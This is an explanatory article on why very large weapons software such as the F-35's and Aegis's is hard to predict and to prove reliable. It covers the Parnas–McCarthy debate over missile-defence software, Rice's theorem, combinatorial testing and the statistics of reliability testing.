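# Predictability and reliability of very large weapons software

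## What predictability and reliability mean for weapons software

Modern warplanes, warships and missile batteries depend on software to steer, combine sensor readings, and aim and release weapons. The largest of these programs have millions of lines of code. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. A weapon can have either property without the other, and the two require different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

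Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008) at California Polytechnic State University for their sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research. They argued that teams of programmers now write programs with millions of lines of code, and that no team member is familiar with all of it. They concluded that "no individual can predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty", because parts of a large program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested. They repeated the passage almost word for word in *Robots in War* (2009).

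They were answering what they called a common misconception, that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. They thought this belief dated from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. The belief is partly right, because a computer does carry out its instructions, and in software written by hand, people wrote all of them. But having written the instructions does not necessarily mean knowing what they will do in combination.

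The claim is also narrower than it may look. It concerns individuals and leaves open what a team could foresee. It denies absolute certainty, which is a very high bar, and it includes no estimate of how often surprises happen. Lin and colleagues offered no measurements for it in that passage, where they cited only Isaac Asimov's fiction, on the dilemmas that simple rules create, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, on behaviour that emerges from complexity. (The software engineer David Parnas had argued the case in more technical detail in 1985, in essays on missile defence.)

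### Lines, modules, interfaces and states

A program might protect a ship by launching decoys to draw incoming missiles away. A line of code is one line of the text that programmers write, and in this program one line might mean "if the missile is closer than 5,000 metres, launch a decoy". Programmers divide a large program into modules, parts that they write and change separately, often in different teams. One module might turn radar echoes into a list of moving objects, another might pick out the missiles, and a third might operate the launcher.

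An interface is what one module may assume about another, for example that the radar module supplies distances in metres and updates them ten times a second. The launcher team can then do its work without reading the radar team's code. One speaker in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* said that changes over 40 years had made the software of Aegis, the US Navy combat system that links the radars and missiles of its cruisers and destroyers, more modular and had made new weapons and sensors easier to add.

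As people usually retell it, the 2008 argument leaves out a premise it needs, which is that modules affect one another in ways their interfaces don't describe. Without that premise, someone could still predict what a command will do even if nobody knows the whole program. If every module kept to its interface, and the interfaces covered everything that mattered, a programmer could predict the result from one module and a short description of the others. But an interface might leave out, for example, that the radar module slows down when it has two hundred objects to follow. The launcher would then act on old distances, even though each team's code does what that team intended.

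The state of a program is the full set of values it holds at one moment. In the decoy program, these are every object on the list, the clock, the operator's settings and the number of decoys left. The state and the inputs together determine what the program does next, so the same command can have different effects at different times. For example, "launch" has a different effect when six decoys are in the tubes than when the tubes are empty. Thirty on/off settings allow more than a billion combinations, and the software in a real weapon holds far more than thirty values.

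Some modules are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The module that picks out missiles might be one. Programmers choose the examples and write the training procedure, which then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the module sorts most of the examples correctly. An engineer can read the 5,000-metre rule and ask whether 5,000 is the right figure, but could print out every number in a learned module and find no statement of why a given object counts as a missile. Lin and colleagues treated learning as a further source of unpredictability, separate from the size of the program.

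### How much code a weapon contains

The F-35 fighter is the usual example of very large weapons software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) put the aircraft's software at more than 24 million lines of code, with 9.5 million on board and the rest in ground systems. The F-35 had about three times as many lines on board as the F-22A and six times as many as the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet. The on-board software needed for operations had grown by 37 percent since the critical design review in 2005.

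Warship software is in the same range. Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, puts the system at 14 million lines of code in *Delivering the Digital Future of Aegis*. Raytheon delivered more than six million lines for the Zumwalt class, according to MarineLink's *Raytheon Zumwalt-class Destroyer Software Development Program*.

These figures are less reliable than they look. For the F-35, BAE Systems' *Software engineers play leading role in F-35 development* (2016) gives more than eight million lines of code for full operational capability, while a Lockheed Martin manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine to expect 19 million. For the F-22, GAO's ratio implies a little over three million lines, while Gizmodo reported five million. The sources probably counted different things, such as airborne code with or without ground code, and planned or finished code. A line count also doesn't show where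 the code came from. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) described the F-35's software as largely C and C++, alongside code from the F-22 in Ada, an older language.

A line count measures how much text people must write, check and maintain, so it is a rough guide to cost and delay. It also supports the premise that nobody knows all of the code. Someone who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than six years to read the F-35's on-board code, and programmers would have changed much of it by then.

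Line count is a poor measure of how hard a program's behaviour is to foresee, because it does not capture the number of possible states or how tightly the modules depend on one another, which matter more. A million lines that list the ballistic properties of shells produce few surprises, while two tiny programs that share a counter can behave unexpectedly. If each program reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back, the total rises by two when they take turns, but by only one when both read it before either writes.

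In 2008, Lin and colleagues assumed that people had written every line of code, so at least one person had once understood each part. That assumption is out of date because AI models now write some defence code. Their output is ordinary, readable code, unlike a learned component, but engineers shift "from creators to reviewers", according to Pentagon guidance on Code.mil. At the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre, teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to a manager in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*.

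The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has regulated AI-assisted software development since September 8, 2026 through an instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported its main terms: AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", developers remain accountable for it, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A person learns less about code by approving it than by writing it, though how much less depends on how carefully they read it.

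### Who can predict what

The 2008 claim is about whether one person can foresee what a large program will do. That question is easy to confuse with whether a team with tools can foresee it, and with whether anyone can predict how often the program will fail.

One person surely cannot predict with certainty how a program of several million lines will respond to every command in every state. Much ordinary prediction is still possible. A pilot who has never read the code knows what the aircraft will do when the stick moves, and is nearly always right. Predictability comes in degrees and varies with the situation, so calling a weapon predictable makes little sense without naming the circumstances.

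Each member of a team knows only part of the program, but together they can run it and watch what it does. If they reproduce the state, inputs and timing exactly, a laboratory run shows what the code will do in the weapon. But it is hard to know which states and inputs the weapon will meet. GAO noted that the F-22A's software worked as expected in the laboratory but then showed significant problems in flight tests. For a recent Aegis upgrade, Lockheed Martin introduced more than 20,000 automated tests. Thirty on/off settings allow about a billion combinations, and 20,000 tests of one combination each would cover about 0.002 percent of them. This fraction understates what testers learn, because they choose cases that stand for many others. But they have to judge which situations are alike, and an unexpected interaction between modules can make that judgement wrong.

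Predicting a rate of failure asks for less. An insurer can forecast how many houses will burn next year without knowing which. In the simplest model, failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per hour, and the probability of running for t hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

A program that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 99 percent chance of completing a ten-hour mission. That figure does not show which mission will fail, or how.

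A flaw in code produces the same failure whenever the same state and inputs recur, so the chance of failure depends on how often the situations that trigger it arise. Engineers call the mix of situations a system meets in use, with their frequencies, its operational profile. Suppose the decoy program fails only when two missiles cross on the radar screen. If that happens in one engagement in 10,000, the flaw hardly matters. If an enemy starts firing in salvos and it happens in one engagement in fifty, failures become 200 times as frequent with no change to the code. A reliability figure therefore describes a program under a particular pattern of use. Unlike bearing wear, which varies from ship to ship, the flaw is present across the fleet because every ship carries the same program, so an opponent who finds it once can exploit it on any ship.

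A program's reliability is different from how well people can foresee its behavior, as two decoy programs show. One has a million lines of code and a learned component. In 10,000 realistic trials it launches at the right moment 9,990 times, but none of its engineers can say which ten trials will fail or why. The other launches a decoy every ten minutes, whatever the radar shows. Anyone could predict its launches to the second, but it is useless against almost every missile. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) made a related distinction for military AI, between whether a system does what people expect and whether people can understand why it does it. The million-line program could do what people expect nearly every time even if they couldn't understand why.

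Whether reliability or predictability matters more depends on the decision being made. A planner deciding how many decoys to buy can use a failure rate. An officer with a friendly helicopter close to the launcher needs to know what this launch will do, and an average over 10,000 trials is of little help, particularly if the ten failures include the trials with helicopters.

### Checking the software and testing the weapon

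Verification is checking that software meets its specification, a statement of what the software is supposed to do. Validation is checking that the system, and so the specification, serves its real purpose in real conditions. If the specification calls for launching a decoy when a missile is 5,000 metres away, and the program always does so, it passes verification. If a new missile covers that distance before the decoy can open, the program fails validation even though it has no programming errors.

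The F-35 had both kinds of shortfall. GAO reported in 2012 that the programme had verified only 4 percent of the requirements for its mission systems, the sensors, communications and electronic warfare equipment that make the aircraft useful in combat. This shortfall was unfinished work. Checking more code would not alone have fixed the other. A test team judged an early version of the aircraft's logistics system inadequate for deployed operations, partly because its weight and connectivity needs made it hard to support detachments away from base.

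Weapons testing divides along roughly similar lines. In developmental testing, the programme that builds the weapon looks for defects and checks the design against technical requirements while engineers can still change it. F-35 developers planned nearly 60,000 flight test points, and flight engineers judged whether each one had met the need. In operational testing, the weapon's ordinary users operate it. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The same law makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independent of the officials who buy weapons and limits the director to an advisory role in developmental testing.

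Developmental and operational testing can overlap, since developmental flights also expose software to conditions that the laboratory lacks, as the F-22A's did. In August 2024 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, proposed merging parts of the two. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* opposed the proposals, arguing that the processes are completely different and that mixing them would compromise the tests. Independence seems the stronger reason for keeping them apart, because a builder who has spent years on a specification is badly placed to notice that the specification itself is wrong.

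The maker of Aegis and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, have described it very differently. A Lockheed Martin director called the company's product "something that works all the time, every time". DOT&E reported that operational testing of one Aegis version "continues to demonstrate" concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the display system and the main radar. The statements may concern different versions, and neither includes a failure rate, so they do not settle how reliable Aegis is. DOT&E put the details in a classified report, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had pulled all its public reports from its website. DOT&E also does not oversee every programme. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route to the field,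 according to a GAO audit described in Scanlon (2026), *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

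## Why no one person can foresee what a large program will do

David Parnas gave the technical reasons that Lin and colleagues left out. He was a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and he sat on a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and enclosed with his resignation letter eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software the shield would need.

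### States, repetition and continuity

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why the products of older kinds of engineering seldom surprise their designers. Continuous functions describe their behaviour, so a small change in input makes a correspondingly small change in output. If a bridge sags 10 millimetres under 20 tonnes and 15 millimetres under 30, an engineer can be confident that the sag under 25 tonnes will be between the two, without testing that load.

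Software can work correctly at every tested value and then fail abruptly at a nearby one. One common format for whole numbers holds values up to 32,767, and in many programs adding one to 32,767 gives −32,768. A tester who tried speeds of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would not see this error.

Parnas thought software was unreliable because it has many states and little repetition, as well as because it jumps from one state to another. Older switching devices also jumped between states, but they had so few that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have far more states, but they consist largely of copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test one copy exhaustively. A large program has many more states than the unrepeated parts of a chip, and it has almost no repetition, because programmers who need the same steps twice usually write them once. Engineers therefore cannot test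 it in either of these ways. Parnas called this "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology".

His contrast is a little too sharp. Much of the arithmetic in a program that aims weapons gives results that change smoothly over most of its range. Programmers can often find the places in the code where the results jump, such as an "if" or the limit of a number format, and testers can try values on either side. But a software tester still learns less from each test than the bridge engineer does, and has to know where to look.

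### Counting combinations

Sixty independent yes/no conditions, such as "radar on" or "tube two empty", can combine in 2^60 ways, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that ran a million tests a second would need about 36,500 years to try each combination once. Ten more conditions would raise that to about 37 million years.

The number of module combinations grows more slowly, but still too fast for one person to examine them all. A program with n modules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a program with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. An engineer who worked 2,000 hours a year and spent an hour on each pair would need about 250 years. A team of 250 could examine the pairs in one year, but would need more than 330 years for the triples at an hour each.

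These counts show that nobody can test every case, but a program can still be predictable. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that testing every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. People trust calculators anyway. The machine applies the same carrying rule to each column of digits, so an engineer who has checked the rule does not need to check every sum. Similarly, a program in which each of sixty conditions lights its own lamp has more than 10^18 combinations but is easy to predict. A large count makes a program hard to predict only where the conditions or modules affect one another.

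### When the result depends on timing

Modules that run concurrently, meaning at the same time, can affect one another through timing alone. Suppose a radar module stores a missile's distance and then its bearing, while a launcher module reads them in the same order. The two writes and two reads can happen in six different orders. In four of them, the launcher module gets a matching pair, either old or new. In the other two, it gets a new distance with an old bearing or the reverse, and the launcher aims at a point where the missile has never been. Each module follows its instructions exactly and passes any test that its team runs on it alone.

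The steps of longer programs can run in far more orders. Two modules of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of twenty steps each in about 138 billion.

Such a fault can also be very rare. Suppose the mismatch can happen only during one microsecond of each radar update, with ten updates a second, and the launcher module reads the position once a second at unrelated moments. On average, one reading in 100,000 will be wrong, or about one in every 28 hours of running. A two-hour laboratory test has only about a 7 percent chance of catching it. Programmers can prevent this particular fault with a lock, which makes the launcher module wait until both numbers are in place. But locks can cause a new fault, in which two modules each hold a lock that the other needs and both wait forever.

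Parnas thought that most programmers understand their work by trying to "think like a computer", following the steps in the order the machine will take them, and that this method fails for concurrent programs. If the order of outside events is unpredictable, so is the order of the steps. When several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to follow, and Parnas thought that only extensive testing could begin to sort out the possibilities.

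### Functions that work alone and fail together

Engineers speak of feature interaction when two functions work separately but fail together, which can happen even without a timing problem. Suppose one team programs a ship's decoy launcher to ignore launch commands, for safety, while a friendly helicopter is within 500 metres. Another team programs it to mark a tube as jammed and try the next if no decoy leaves within one second of a command. A launch command given while a helicopter is that close can then cause the program to mark every working tube as jammed.

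Suppose a missile approaches a ship while a helicopter is close by. A hold blocks decoy launches while the helicopter is near, so tube one does not fire. The jam routine marks it as jammed and tries tube two, which the hold also blocks. After six seconds the program has marked all six tubes as jammed. When the helicopter flies off, the software still will not fire the six good decoys. Both functions met their specifications, but neither team wrote down that a tube that does not fire may be either jammed or on hold.

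On NASA's space shuttle, four identical computers ran the same flight program and voted on critical calculations. To make the shuttle more dependable, engineers included a fifth computer that ran a different program as a backup. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, on an early launch attempt the backup program could not synchronise with the other four computers, and NASA had to postpone the flight 20 minutes before the scheduled launch.

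Some interactions appear only when a system grows. Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, described an exercise with the US military's worldwide command network. The network carried messages fast enough in routine operation, but its performance fell steeply once operators connected more regional centres.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

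A computer cannot always foresee what a program will do by reading it, either. Henry Gordon Rice proved this limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does and not how its text looks. For any such property, no single method can take every possible program and always correctly determine whether the program has it.

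No analyser can tell, for every program, whether it will ever fire a launcher. If one could, it could also tell whether any program finishes. Given a program P that has nothing to do with launchers, someone could write a new program that runs P and then fires. The new program fires exactly when P finishes, so the analyser would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can do this for all programs. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

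*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a program that takes an equation from the user and tries whole numbers, from zero up, until it finds a solution. It stops at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 for x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0, but runs forever for x² + 1 = 0. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell which equations of this kind have whole-number solutions, so no analyser can always tell whether the program will stop.

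Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not forbid proofs about particular ones. For example, anyone who remembers that squares are never negative can see that a program will never reach a step that runs only if x² + 1 is zero. Engineers can still prove something about one program, or write their programs in a style that makes proof easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that people usually analyse programs in very specific contexts, where the general limit may not be a problem. Toolmakers can also settle for an analyser that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that rejects some safe programs so that it never accepts an unsafe one.

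The main drawback is limited automation. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) concludes that people will have to help a proving tool with some programs, for example by supplying a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.

Rice's theorem gives only weak support to the claim about large weapons software. The theorem does not depend on a program's size, as the short equation program shows, or on how much one person can know. It also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real weapon's computer has a finite number of states. In theory someone could work through them all, though even sixty conditions are too many to do this in practice.

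### The missile-defence debate

Parnas's case against SDI did not rest only on the general nature of software. He listed six features of the battle-management program, which would track incoming missiles and assign weapons to them:

1. Nobody would know for certain how the targets and decoys behaved until the battle began.
2. The attacker could disrupt the links between computers, sensors and weapons, so nobody could say in advance which parts would be working.
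3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use.
4. The war would be too short for people to intervene much or to correct the program.
5. The program had to meet strict deadlines, but its workload depended on the attack, so engineers could not work out even the worst case with confidence.
6. The system would join many kinds of sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own that people could change independently.

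In Parnas's experience, military software became reliable through testing and correction. He recalled helicopters carrying programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes found on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He dismissed mathematical proof as an alternative because the proved programs he had seen by 1985 were well under 500 lines long.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted replies within weeks. In McCarthy's *Computing for SDI* (1985), dated July 28, and McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), dated August 7, he denied that computer science contains any principle limiting how many lines of correct code people can write. More lines mean more work and more money, but there is no number at which correctness becomes impossible. Nobody had yet settled what SDI's sensors and weapons would be, so estimates of the program's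 size were guesses. (By 1990, according to Adams, they ranged from 10 million lines to more than 40 million.)

McCarthy also thought engineers could do without a battle test. They could simulate attacks more demanding than any they expected, prove parts of the program correct, and have a computer check the proofs. He pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He gave its length loosely, as about 10 million instructions in the July draft and close to 50 million lines in the August one. He added that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attacker.

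McCarthy was right that no such limit exists, but the claim he quoted about lines of code came from another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, who had told the journal *Science* that there was no valid prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) notes that Parnas said his argument did not depend on the program's size. Someone might write a perfect battle-management program, but Parnas argued that nobody would have good grounds for believing it was perfect, or even adequate, before a missile attack.

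The telephone network is also easier to make reliable than missile defence. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the long-distance system became highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Bowyer compared six systems on six difficulties, such as strict deadlines, an intelligent adversary and the need to coordinate many computers. Missile defence had all six, a fighter jet had four in full and one in part, and telephone switching had one in full and one in part. Parnas's conclusion therefore applies less strongly to the F-35 or Aegis, because crews can practise with those systems and programmers can correct them over years of service, although the enemy's behaviour remains uncertain.

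The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas left, gave a more practical answer than McCarthy's. In its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group accepted that software technology faced fairly inflexible limits on complexity and reliability, and that a full-scale test would be impossible short of war. The members proposed changing the shield so that it needed simpler software. Contractors had been designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. The group preferred a decentralised design, in which local "battle groups" of satellites would fight largely on their own.

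Tight coordination, for example to keep two weapons from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases, and the group thought it caused many reliability and testing problems. If the parts acted more or less independently, engineers could test a small part and estimate how the whole would perform. Planners already reasoned this way about offensive missiles. If one type hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they could apply that success rate to the whole force.

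If 1,000 modules all affect one another, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If this design splits them into 100 separate groups of ten, and they affect one another only within a group, there are 4,500 pairs and 12,000 triples. This is a better reply to Parnas than McCarthy's, because it reduces the interactions that make the program hard to predict.

But the battle groups have to be independent, and groups that all ran the same program would share its flaws. Parnas had seen programs survive the loss of some of their parts only when such losses were unlikely and statistically independent, and when the system had spare capacity, flexible deadlines and a history from which engineers could predict the likely failures. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions. The proposed design also kept some tight coordination, for central command and for combining sensor data within local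 zones.

Charles Seitz, a member of the group, defended its view against Parnas in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Bowyer's admittedly oversimplified summary, Parnas argued "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". Bowyer judged that Seitz had not refuted the technical argument, which seems right at least about confidence before first use. Frederick Brooks, an authority on software projects, agreed with Parnas that software has vastly more states than hardware and few repeated parts, but told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the system with existing methods.

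In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war, meaning that it would lose at least 90 percent of its expected performance. This estimate was based on judgement rather than measurement. SDI officials replied that the Minuteman missile and Aegis had also entered service without complete testing. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so neither view was tested in battle.

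### Most known failures need only a few conditions

Parnas and his critics argued about possible failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in real programs and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "high" and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two.

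One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system with earlier findings on medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and more than 70 percent of the browser and server failures needed only one or two. Testing every pair of settings could have exposed 97 percent of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls.

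Some famous failures had equally simple causes. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was greater than Ariane 4's, which produced a number its software failed to convert. The US Navy ship Yorktown lost its computer network and was left disabled after a zero in one database field led to a division by zero.

This finding greatly reduces the number of tests that matter. Take a program with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10^20 combinations. Suppose that no failure needs more than four conditions. Testers then only have to make sure that every setting of every group of four inputs turns up in some test. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs out of 20, and 10,000 settings for each choice, so there are 48,450,000 settings to cover. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these at once. The theoretical minimum is

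48,450,000 / 4,845 = 10,000 tests.

Kuhn and colleagues expected that about 20,000 tests would be enough in practice, and a computer can generate them. By covering every group of four inputs, a tester can find clashes that a programmer might never guess.

Later work from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, supports the pattern. *Our Research Program* states that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that the method still cannot guarantee testers will find every defect.

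How well the result carries over to weapons is less clear. Kuhn and colleagues warned that their method may work less well for real-time software, where the order of events matters, and most weapons software is real-time. The launcher can read a new distance with an old bearing under ordinary settings if the timing is bad. Kuhn and colleagues also mentioned the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after a complex series of events left critical processes deadlocked. In tests of an autonomous planning program on another NASA spacecraft, trying all pairs of values exposed more than 80 percent of some kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the interface bugs.

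Another limitation is that the records cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, and 233 of the 342 medical recalls lacked the detail needed for a count. A flaw that needs eight conditions at once may not have caused a failure yet. Even so, the study weakens the idea that surprises come mainly from complexity that no one could grasp, because many came from small combinations that nobody had tried.

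### What a team can know

Knowing a whole program is not always enough to predict what it will do. A programmer could learn every line of the equation-solving program in an afternoon and still not know whether the program will stop when given a hard equation. Knowing the whole program is also unnecessary if the interfaces are complete, so the fact that no individual knows all of it does not mean that nobody can predict it.

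Suppose three teams write the decoy program, which should launch a decoy when a missile comes within 5,000 metres. The radar team promises that its distances are never more than 0.1 seconds old when tracking up to 200 objects. The team that identifies missiles promises an answer within 0.2 seconds, and the launcher team promises a launch within 0.3 seconds. The total delay is therefore at most 0.6 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 180 metres in that time, so the decoy will leave while the missile is between 4,820 and 5,000 metres away. The three teams together have predicted what the whole program will do, although nobody has read more than a third of its code.

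A complete interface has to cover delays, shared memory and processors, and what happens when something goes wrong. For the jammed tubes, the interface needed a third answer, "held", besides "launched" and "jammed". Each team also has to keep its promise in every state the interface allows, not only in the states it tested.

The promises must also fit together. If the radar team assumes there will be no more than 200 objects, somebody has to make sure that the limit holds or specify what the program will do with the 201st. Promises can also be circular. Suppose the radar module delivers on time only if the launcher module frees the processor promptly, and the launcher module frees the processor promptly only if the radar data arrive on time. Both promises can hold while neither module does anything. Because teams change their modules separately, they have to check the promises again after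 each change.

Parnas himself was a leading advocate of this approach, which he called information hiding. Designers put each decision that might change inside a single module, hidden behind its interface. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to demonstrate the method by building a second version of an existing real-time program. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas reported that the method reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither.

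His group struggled to design good interfaces, such as one that would hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the other modules. He concluded that designing good interfaces takes broad experience of similar systems. By that reasoning, a system like Aegis, which engineers have revised for decades, is more likely to have good interfaces than a weapon with no predecessor.

A learned component's behaviour is harder to guarantee. The team that trained the component can report how often it recognised missiles in tests, but usually cannot promise that it will recognise every missile the interface allows. The other teams can then calculate only a success rate for the whole program.

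The prediction about the decoy also depended on a missile speed of 300 metres a second, but nothing guarantees that an enemy missile will fly at that speed. At 900 metres a second, a missile covers 540 metres during the same delay, so the decoy may not leave until the missile is 4,460 metres away, even though all three teams have kept their promises.

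## How much testing is needed to show that failures are rare

Testers can try to show that failures are rare even when nobody can predict a particular failure. They run the weapon many times in realistic conditions and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of runs they need. That number is manageable for the reliability buyers expect of many missiles, but far too large to be practical for the reliability regulators expect of an airliner's critical systems.

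### Trials without a failure

Suppose the decoy program fails with probability p in each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A program that fails one time in 20 has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 trials, so 20 successes are weak evidence that it does any better. Testers who want confidence C keep going until a program that bad would have only a 1 − C chance of passing every trial:

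(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 95 percent confidence in 95 percent reliability, C is 0.95 and p is 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials with no failures. If they allow one failure, they need 93 trials, because an unreliable program is then more likely to pass.

| Reliability to show, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
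|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.99 percent | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

When p is small, the number of failure-free trials needed is close to 3/p. Testers have to decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If they plan 59 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 93, accepting the program if it doesn't fail again, a program that is exactly 95 percent reliable has about a 7.5 percent chance of passing, not 5 percent.

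*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that 95 percent confidence, in the classical sense, means that software worse than the required limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the program has a 95 percent probability of being reliable. A Bayesian assessor instead starts with beliefs about how likely each possible failure probability is and revises them as results come in.

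### What a missile programme can afford

Every live shot uses up a missile, so programmes fire few of them. The US Army fired four Precision Strike Missiles, which it launches from trucks and tracked vehicles, in the operational test it finished in September 2025 (Ames 2025, *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*). Earlier that year it had fired the last eight shots of a separate qualification series. Even if all 12 succeeded, they would show only that the missile is at least 78 percent reliable, at 95 percent confidence. The four operational shots alone would show at least 47 percent. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* gives no success rate because the office put its findings in classified reports, but it urges the Army to pay for more test missiles and for reliability testing "with statistical confidence".

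The US Air Force has cut the planned flights of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five, according to a GAO audit covered in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Five successes in five flights would support 55 percent reliability, compared with 65 percent for seven in seven.

An older cruise missile, JASSM, had a better record. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an independent board scored 15 of 16 test shots as successes. That is a success rate of 94 percent, but a missile that worked only 74 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of doing at least that well.

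Showing that a weapon is unreliable can take far fewer tests than showing that it is reliable. In fiscal year 2025, only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a missile for attacking air defences, succeeded, according to FlightGlobal. A missile with 90 percent reliability would succeed at most once in three tests less than 3 percent of the time. The AARGM-ER was still in development, so engineers may correct the causes of the failures, but three tests were enough to cast serious doubt on the version tested.

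These figures cover the whole missile, including its motor, fins and warhead. Engineers can run the guidance software many more times in a laboratory, where each trial costs little. How much those trials show about reliability in combat depends on how closely the laboratory reproduces combat conditions.

### Hours without a failure

Software that runs continuously, such as flight controls, needs a calculation in hours. With a constant failure rate λ, setting the chance of T failure-free hours, e^(−λT), equal to 0.05 gives

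λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T.

If a program runs for T hours without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 failure-free hours, or four months on one machine. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about three billion, or roughly 340,000 years.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from civil aviation, where US guidance applied it to catastrophic failures per hour of flight but excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think it excessive. If one critical system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They thought it unreasonable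 to exempt software from numerical limits that apply to everything else.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated the testing time for a similar goal, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that meets this goal has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. The wait would be about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well.

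Fixing bugs as they are found still leaves the required testing time impractically long. Engineers use reliability growth models to extrapolate from the failures they have found and fixed. Butler and Finelli applied one to data on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and would need about 340,000 years of testing to find the last of them. The program with the shortest estimate would need 45,000 years.

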